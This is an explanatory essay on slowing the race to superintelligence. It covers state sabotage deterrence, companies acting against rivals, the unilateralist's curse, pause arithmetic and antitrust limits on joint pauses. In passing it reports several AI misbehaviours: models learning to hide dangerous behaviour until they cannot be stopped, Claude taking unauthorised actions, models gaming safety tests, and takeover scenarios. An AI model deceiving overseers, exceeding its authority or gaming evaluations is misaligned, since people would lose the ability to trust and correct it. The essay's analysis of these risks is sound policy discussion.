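Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials believed the wider campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded from international inspectors' figures that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks, which would mean the delay was much shorter.

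A short delay could matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. If a rival leads by six months, a six-month setback removes its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. But the Iraqi case is a warning against attacking a project whose purpose is unclear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. An attack on a commercial Chinese data centre could persuade China's government to start.

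None of these three targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

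### Whether restraint would be returned

A country will slow its AI research under threat only if it believes that its rival will slow down too. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably retaliate instead of backing down. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own research, which would make a settlement easier.

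The country also needs some assurance about what its rival would do with a lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that no promise could provide this, since an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such a pledge is hard to believe. A country that becomes overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about consequences that restrain it today, such as damage to its reputation. Its leaders may be replaced, or may want more once they can get it. An aggressive government could also make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait until it was powerful enough to break it.

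But Patell and Guest argue that a moderately credible promise could be enough to keep a rival from starting a war, because the rival may doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, that the United States will build it first, or that the United States would want to destroy the rival. The promise also needs to last only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

### A crisis over a data centre

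*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes a hypothetical mistake that could easily escalate, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Suppose the analysts think there is a 10% chance that the chips are for a secret, fully automated research project. They then learn that the site has tight security and that several leading AI researchers have moved there. They would expect these signs at 80% of such projects but also at 30% of ordinary data centres. The chance of a secret project rises to only about 23%. An official who hears that the evidence fits a secret project may think the chance is much higher.

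If the project is real, waiting for better intelligence might let China get too far ahead to stop, so the president approves covert sabotage as the cautious option. The Chinese operators notice the damage and suspect the United States. They move some of the work to a hidden site and cut off outside access.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival gives "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions if it responds to pressure by protecting its project and refusing to negotiate. In this case, though, an innocent operator would do much the same, because somebody has just attacked it. The Americans take the new secrecy as proof and launch an open cyberattack, which also disrupts Chinese banks and hospitals that use the cloud service. China's leaders must decide whether this was an attempt to stop an AI project or the start of a war. Each side knows the other may be about to strike, so both have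 a reason to strike first.

Officials could have stopped this at several points. They could have asked about the site over a hotline, and China could have invited inspectors before the first act of sabotage. But both steps would have been much easier if the two governments had arranged them before the crisis.

### The odds and an alternative

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the strategy works as predicted. The figures are personal judgments, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

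Whether states should want threats of sabotage to work depends partly on how hard they think it is to make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks nobody will manage it without a long delay may accept even a considerable risk of war to get one. Someone who expects current safety methods to succeed has much less to gain from a delay. Barnett and Scher, who think a long delay is necessary, still rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high. They also point out that if states stopped fearing each other, companies might rush to build superintelligence for profit.

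Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, have also looked for ways to promote stability by protecting AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that countries would have less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches are nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining easy to sabotage. A resilient industry would be safer from a mistaken attack like the one in the imagined crisis, but harder to stop if the danger were real.

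## The case against companies stopping their rivals

Unlike a government that threatens sabotage, a company has no spies to find out what a rival is building, no diplomats to negotiate with it, and no claim to act for a country's citizens. It also stands to make money if the rival fails. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously therefore think companies should leave their competitors' projects alone, though they disagree about what to do instead. Amodei wants a careful company to set an example that other companies will follow. Some people want it to help protect society from whatever its competitors release. Defenders of open models would welcome the competitors, because they think many developers are safer than a few.

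### Influence by example

In Amodei's "race to the top", as he explained in November 2026, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes other companies to adopt it. The term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a particular practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

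A company can use this kind of influence without breaking the law, giving anyone a reason to retaliate or deciding whether a competitor is dangerous. Embedded evaluators are a promising recent case. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Altman has said OpenAI will adopt them too. But he said so within hours of Amodei's essay, too soon for job candidates to have influenced the decision, and the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure to accept more scrutiny.

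A competitor will copy a practice if losing candidates and customers would hurt it more than adopting the practice would. Losing a few candidates might persuade it to publish a risk report, but probably not to hold back a finished model for three months. Amodei also gives no figures for the effect of hiring.

Some employees who care about safety leave the leading AI companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly.

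Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because staying ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's example reduced the risk from every other company by a tenth, but the competition Anthropic creates raised that risk by a fifth, the risk would be 8% higher than if Anthropic did not exist. Amodei believes the balance is favourable, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Checking whether the balance is favourable would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

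### Defence against what rivals release

Karnofsky argues for defensive deployment because he thinks a safe AI can do useful work before a dangerous one arrives. The safe AI can find and fix security holes that a hostile AI would exploit, and compete for the money and allies that a misaligned AI would need to become powerful. He therefore thinks a careful developer should hold its AI back until it is confident that the AI is safe, then deploy it urgently.

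Defence has two advantages over attacking a competitor. It works against developers that nobody has noticed, whereas a company that sabotages one reckless project is just as exposed to the next. Misjudging a competitor also matters less, because repairing software vulnerabilities keeps out ordinary criminals even if the competitor turns out to be harmless.

But the defending AI has to be roughly as capable as the attacking one, so a careful developer must stay near the frontier. That developer must also be right that its own AI is safe. Karnofsky warns that training a model to stop behaving dangerously may teach it to hide the behaviour until nobody can stop it. A company could then put a misaligned AI in charge of everyone's security. He says a company should deploy its AI only if waiting is riskier, but the company estimates both risks itself and makes money only by deploying. Karnofsky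 doesn't rely on defence alone and would also have governments look for dangerous projects and stop them if necessary.

Other defences, such as societal resilience, don't require advanced AI. Societal resilience is a society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and then recover. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is more resilient to a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a misaligned AI.

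Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning every model or keeping models away from dangerous people. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would leave some time to prepare.

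Resilience may not stay neglected for long. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion towards it, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier given a reason to avoid drastic action against AI projects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. If they are right, drastic measures to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would do great harm without any benefit. The main dangers would be familiar ones such as inequality, and a company that shut down its competitors would make them worse.

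This position is weakest if AI soon takes over AI research, because institutions might not be able to keep up. A hospital, for example, cannot rewrite its emergency plans every few months. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their tests. But OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Resilience also assumes that enough people survive to recover, which is reasonable for a cyberattack or a small epidemic but not for an AI that could kill everyone.

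### The case for many developers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open models, whose weights anyone can download, when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that wide access would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would let outsiders examine the models for flaws. He also thought that large institutions with plenty of computing power could restrain any small group that misused a model.

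On this view, a company that stops its competitors creates a new danger, because nobody would be left to notice its mistakes or resist its demands. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) raises the related objection that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people, tends to concentrate power and decisions "in an engineering elite". The paper favors AI that people take part in and that extends what they can do together.

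Having more developers also means more chances for one to make a disastrous mistake, so the argument depends on how well the others can contain it. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI. With two developers, each able to contain the other's failure half the time, the chance of an uncontained failure is about 2%. With ten developers who together contain 95% of failures, the chance falls to about 1%. But if nobody can contain a failure, the risk is about 4% with two developers and 18% with ten.

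Open models make containment harder in one respect, because their developers cannot take them back.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who hold these positions can all object that no company is a fit judge of its rivals. A company can test a competitor's products, but it rarely sees the competitor's unreleased models. It would also gain customers if the competitor had to stop. And a rule that let Anthropic decide that OpenAI is too dangerous to continue would let OpenAI make the same decision about Anthropic.

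Even selfless companies would intervene too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most of them may see this, but the action will still happen if just one person is too optimistic. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-19th century. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported and released a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

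If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a rival dangerous enough to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If at least three had to agree first, the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 0.9%.

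A vote gives much less protection if the companies tend to make the same mistakes. They may all believe the same false rumour about a rival, or rely on the same misleading test. The table keeps each company's chance of error at 10% and changes only how often they all reach the same verdict.

| How the companies judge | At least one wrongly condemns the rival | At least three do |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 41% | 0.9% |
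| Independently half the time, identically half the time | 25% | 5.4% |
| Always identically | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors therefore weaken both the curse and the remedy. When all five companies always agree, the vote is no better than one company's opinion. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges in a footnote that people in real cases are unlikely to have independent information.

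The companies might also share a bias. The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world, but a company can profit from its rival's removal. If this incentive raised each company's chance of error from 10% to 20%, then even if the companies judged independently, the chance that at least one would attack would rise to 67%, and the chance that at least three would agree to attack would rise to about 6%.

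### Ways to lift the curse

A company can reduce the danger by sharing its evidence with others who could act. If they still disagree, it should ask why it alone is alarmed enough to attack. The most likely explanation may be that it has made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each person should be when others could also act, using a simple case where an action is as likely to be good as bad and the typical error is one unit. Someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

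People can also agree to obey a law or a majority vote, even if they privately think it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American biologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They did so at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which led to guidelines for resuming the research.

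The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block a good plan. If a coordinated pause needs all five companies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse. So the argument against letting one company attack also applies to giving every company a veto over a pause. A majority vote would help with both problems, but only if the companies that lost the vote complied.

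A serious objection is that many of history's benefactors acted without permission. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from a little recklessness. Ellsberg's leak also differs from sabotage because he gave other people information and left them to decide what to do with it.

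Conformity can also strengthen a group that ought to be weaker. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel. The public is better off if each boss is ready to leave the cartel as soon as it suits him. Five AI companies that voted on which projects were too dangerous could use the same practice to keep out a sixth company. One remedy would be to include outsiders in the vote, since the public bears much of the risk from a reckless project and from an attack on that project.

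### Suspicion of the leaders' motives

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. Many critics suspect that leading AI companies want this, and that they call for a slowdown because it would help them stay ahead.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) describes several ways a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. It might delay stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. The leading companies could also concentrate on earning back what they had spent, and blame the pause if their models stopped improving. That last motive is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's progress the same month. The company released GPT-6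 Astra, a model with major gains in science and coding, and revealed that a more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

A rule can favour large companies even if it is the same for everyone. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but 20% for one that earned $100 million. Legislators can reduce this effect by applying the rule only to the most capable models, or by paying for the audits.

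Karpf argues that Amodei's three steps would all benefit Anthropic, which already runs the kinds of tests and audits it wants the government to require of others. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

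Others doubt that the companies are even sincere in their concern. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's June statement, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Scientific American pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the statement came only days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) is suspicious of technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it.

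Companies' private actions are better evidence of their intentions than their public statements. The New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long announced one position while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

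Defenders of the companies reply that a costly commitment is evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of being sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would call for a slowdown, such a call should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. But if 40% of sincere companies and only 5% of insincere ones would delay a valuable model, a delay should raise it to 89%. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is evidence of this kind, though a delay is less convincing from a company that is far enough ahead to keep its lead anyway.

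However, a company that proved its good intentions could still be the one that misjudged its rival, because the unilateralist's curse arises even if everyone is sincere. A selfish motive also does not make a proposal bad. A safety test that would prevent a disaster is worth requiring even if the company that suggested it would profit.

### If a rival's system really is catastrophic

People who oppose intervention still have to say what a company should do when it is right that a rival's AI is unsafe. A reckless company may ignore a good example, and defences may fail. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Somebody who believes this might see a few wrongful attacks on competitors as a small harm by comparison.

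Suppose one rival in 20 is catastrophic. Five companies judge each rival independently, and each company recognises a catastrophic rival 80% of the time but mistakes a harmless one for catastrophic 10% of the time. If any company may act alone, the companies will attack almost every catastrophic rival, but only 11% of the rivals they attack will be catastrophic. If at least three must agree, that share rises to 85%, but they will miss about 6% of the catastrophic rivals.

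With these figures, letting companies act alone is better only if missing a catastrophic rival is more than about 130 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. Human extinction would surely be that much worse than damage to one company's computers, but an attack on a harmless rival might also make extinction more likely, by provoking retaliation or by making everyone else race harder, as Critch feared. If each mistaken attack raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points, letting companies act alone would increase the total danger, even if every attack on a catastrophic rival succeeded. Since past sabotage has usually only delayed its targets, the real threshold is probably lower.

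A company that wants to attack a rival may itself be building a catastrophic system. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A company with strong evidence against a rival can give it to a government, which has the legal power to investigate and perhaps to stop the project. But the government may already have decided not to act. In September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying that "the Chinese won't pause" and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. The company could then publish its evidence, so that employees, investors, voters and other governments could act on it. If none of them did, the company could only keep strengthening its defences, and those who oppose intervention by companies have to accept that this might not be enough.

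## How much time a partial slowdown buys

A company that does not try to stop its rivals can still slow its own work. Whether this delays dangerous AI or only changes who builds it depends mainly on how far behind the next developer is.

Suppose four developers are moving at the same speed towards the same dangerous level of capability. Company A leads, and B, C and D are two, four and eight months behind it. If A alone stops for six months, that level is reached two months later than it would have been, because B gets there first. A ends up four months behind B.

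| Who stops | For how long | Who gets there first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | B | 2 months |
| A and C | 12 months | B | 2 months |
| A and B | 12 months | C | 4 months |
| A, B and C | 12 months | D | 8 months |
| All four | 12 months | A | 12 months |

The delay equals the length of the pause or the lag of the leading developer outside it, whichever is shorter. In this illustrative example, C's restraint adds no delay if B keeps going. Once B has joined, C's participation adds four months, more than B's did. Lengthening the pause helps only if enough developers take part.

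A gains two months by stopping alone, but doing so may also increase risk. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies need a lead to take demanding precautions, such as holding back when a situation looks risky. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

### Rivals that copy and rivals that speed up

Real followers may not keep a steady speed. If a follower relies on copying the leader, it will slow down when the leader does. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. They argue that the size of today's gap matters less than how large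 it would be if American companies slowed down.

D can keep learning from A's existing models until it catches up with them, so a pause does not slow D immediately. Suppose A, B and C stop for a year when A is three months short of the dangerous level, and D moves at half speed once it has nothing left to copy. D needs eight months to reach the point where A stopped, then six more to cover the remaining distance. It reaches the dangerous level after 14 months, instead of the 11 it would have needed at full speed. Since A would have got there in three months, the pause delays the dangerous level by 11 months rather than eight. If A had stopped just short of that level, the delay would still be eight months, because D could have copied A almost all the way. D's dependence on copying therefore adds more to the delay when the pause starts early.

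Rivals might also speed up. They could hire researchers tired of waiting, win customers who want a newer model, or raise money from investors who see a chance to take the lead. If D copied nothing and worked a quarter faster, it would make the same 11 months of progress in just under nine, and the delay would shrink to less than six months. In Gan's model of three competing companies, however, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

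### How far apart the developers are

Amodei estimated in November that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six months to a year. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs one.

Estimates of China's lag vary more. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed thought the gap might reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record.

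A 3% gap in test scores and a nine-month gap in progress can both be accurate, because a small difference in scores may represent a lot of work when both models answer nearly every question correctly. Comparisons of released models also leave out any better models that companies haven't released.

If these estimates are roughly right, one American company stopping alone could gain a few weeks to a few months. All the American companies stopping together could gain perhaps four to twelve months, or longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on theirs.

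### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

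Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic led by one month and stopped all its work for six weeks, it would delay the most advanced AI by only a month, because a rival would overtake it after that. If it led by two months, the delay would be the full six weeks. But Anthropic stopped much less than all its work, and its other research and development continued, including work that makes AI more capable.

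A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had given up anything, since it might have just finished pretraining other models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose such a public deception. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

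### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated, using its model of AI progress, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The project's model simulates how quickly AI takes over the work of improving AI, so the project can estimate how long a given restriction would delay each milestone. The model assumes that computing power grows on a fixed schedule and that AI's judgment about which experiments to run improves quickly. The project's recent forecasts also draw on METR's review of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI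 researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot.

A delay of two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks, so it has roughly the effect of losing that share of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made in that time. This makes sense if most progress during those weeks comes from other work. Researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and look for better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

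The delay also happens only once, whereas the waiting periods Amodei has proposed would apply again after each significantly better model. Lifland gives these median estimates for them:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
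| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's 14-day experiment could achieve more than its six-week delay if the company continued it. The larger estimates depend on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days. He deliberately assumed that all progress would stop during each wait. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model.

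OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity has the same weakness as Anthropic's delay, since both act mainly on pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the proposal useful but worse than other ways of slowing down. Companies could also game the measure, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. Such a model might be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

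All of these estimates depend on how quickly AI research accelerates. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will be useful in the real world. This one debatable assumption moved the date when AI could outperform top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than the effect of any of the proposed waiting periods. The estimate of two to three days is best read as evidence that delaying one stage of training has a small effect, not as a precise measurement.

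### Whether a year or two would be enough

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, so they conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months after each model.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough anyway. He does not think researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work, so he wants an agreement with China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the project's preferred alternative to a race, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A delay that long is possible only if every capable developer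 joins the agreement.

Amodei's strategy assumes that excellent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and Mowshowitz identifies this assumption as the point on which they disagree. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the approach will keep working.

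A few months of more careful engineering could remove much of the danger if carelessness is its main cause, but careful work with existing methods may not be enough if nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than its developers. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence favours Lifland on this point. Amodei could answer that companies don't need a complete solution before they start, because each generation of models can help make the next one safe. In that case, the time they need depends on how much safety research those models can reliably do.

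Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and he wants a pause to last until alignment and security are in a much better state, rather than for a fixed period (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). Decker disagrees about the urgency and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

### Using a lead now or saving it

A company with a two-month lead can use those two months only once. The blogger Scott Alexander wants careful companies to be able to save their lead in case a global pause never happens. As Buterin (2026) describes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies would build as large a lead as possible, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and work on making it safe. They would release their AI at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

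Saving the lead for later makes sense if a month of safety research will be more useful when researchers can study more powerful models. But the companies would have to recognise the critical moment before they pass it, and still have a lead when it comes. Racing to enlarge the lead also brings that moment closer and gives followers better models to copy. Buterin himself objects that anyone who believes they are the good side can justify racing this way.

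*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company could stop first and resume if nobody followed. During the pause, it would move its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. In the earlier example, A could risk most of its lead by stopping for six weeks and still be about two weeks ahead of B. If B and C joined it for a year, the delay could reach eight months.

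Irving argues that promising to pause if others do is not always easier than pausing. A company that makes such a promise must later judge, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have done enough, whereas one that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and refine the definition with others later.

### What to do with the time

A slowdown can make AI safer even if it hardly delays anything, because people who would have been making models more capable can work on safety. After Claude took unauthorised actions earlier in 2026, Anthropic paused some training, moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safety and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Six weeks of work by 150 engineers is about 17 years of work by one person.

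The most useful work would fix problems that get harder to fix once more capable models exist. Security has to improve before a new model is built, because a thief who copies the weights can keep them after the developer improves its defences. Monitoring also has to improve before large groups of more capable agents start working inside the company.

Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before it returned to its old work. This is a better test than a date, because a team that has made no progress cannot go back just because six weeks have passed. For the January decision, good evidence of progress would be that professional attackers could no longer reach model weights they could reach in November, or that monitors caught misbehaviour they had previously missed. Alignment is harder to judge because a model that behaves better on familiar tests may only have learned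 to pass them. Evaluators would need tests that the company had not used in training.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He wanted them to use the extra time to introduce such controls, and to slow down in a predictable way that others could verify. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends that outside assessors measure how fast AI is improving, how much of the research it does and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would show whether a company had moved its effort to safety or only postponed one training run while continuing its other capabilities work.

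## Whether companies may lawfully agree to slow down, and how they could check each other

One company slowing down alone gains little time, so the leading companies would have to slow down together. Antitrust law makes that risky. A dependable agreement needs definite terms, a way to check on each member and a penalty for cheating, but the same features would help prove in court that competitors had made an illegal deal.

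### Why an agreement to delay can be illegal

Antitrust law relies on competition to give customers better products and lower prices. If every maker of a drug agreed to hold back its improved version for a year, patients would pay the same for a worse medicine, and no maker would lose sales to the others. The makers might have good reasons, but patients would still lose the protection of competition.

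In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a company that decides on its own to delay its product does not violate it. Taken literally, the section would ban most business partnerships, so since 1911 the courts have applied it only to unreasonable restraints.

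Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason". They ask how much the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits less restrictively. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

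Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a joint pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason in that case because college football teams cannot put on a season without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down their limit on televised games. AI companies would find it hard to argue for the same treatment, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

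If companies lose such a case, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of the conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and an illegal slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable for a year. The subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

### The carmakers and the engineers

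In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on the equipment royalty-free. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none of them would install new equipment before the others, and that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models.

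The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls, and to license the shared patents to others free of charge. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is a weak precedent, but it does show that the government may regard a joint delay in technology as an antitrust violation even without price fixing. The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that made their products less harmful, while AI companies would be delaying products they thought harmful. That difference helps the AI companies only if a court is willing to consider their reasons.

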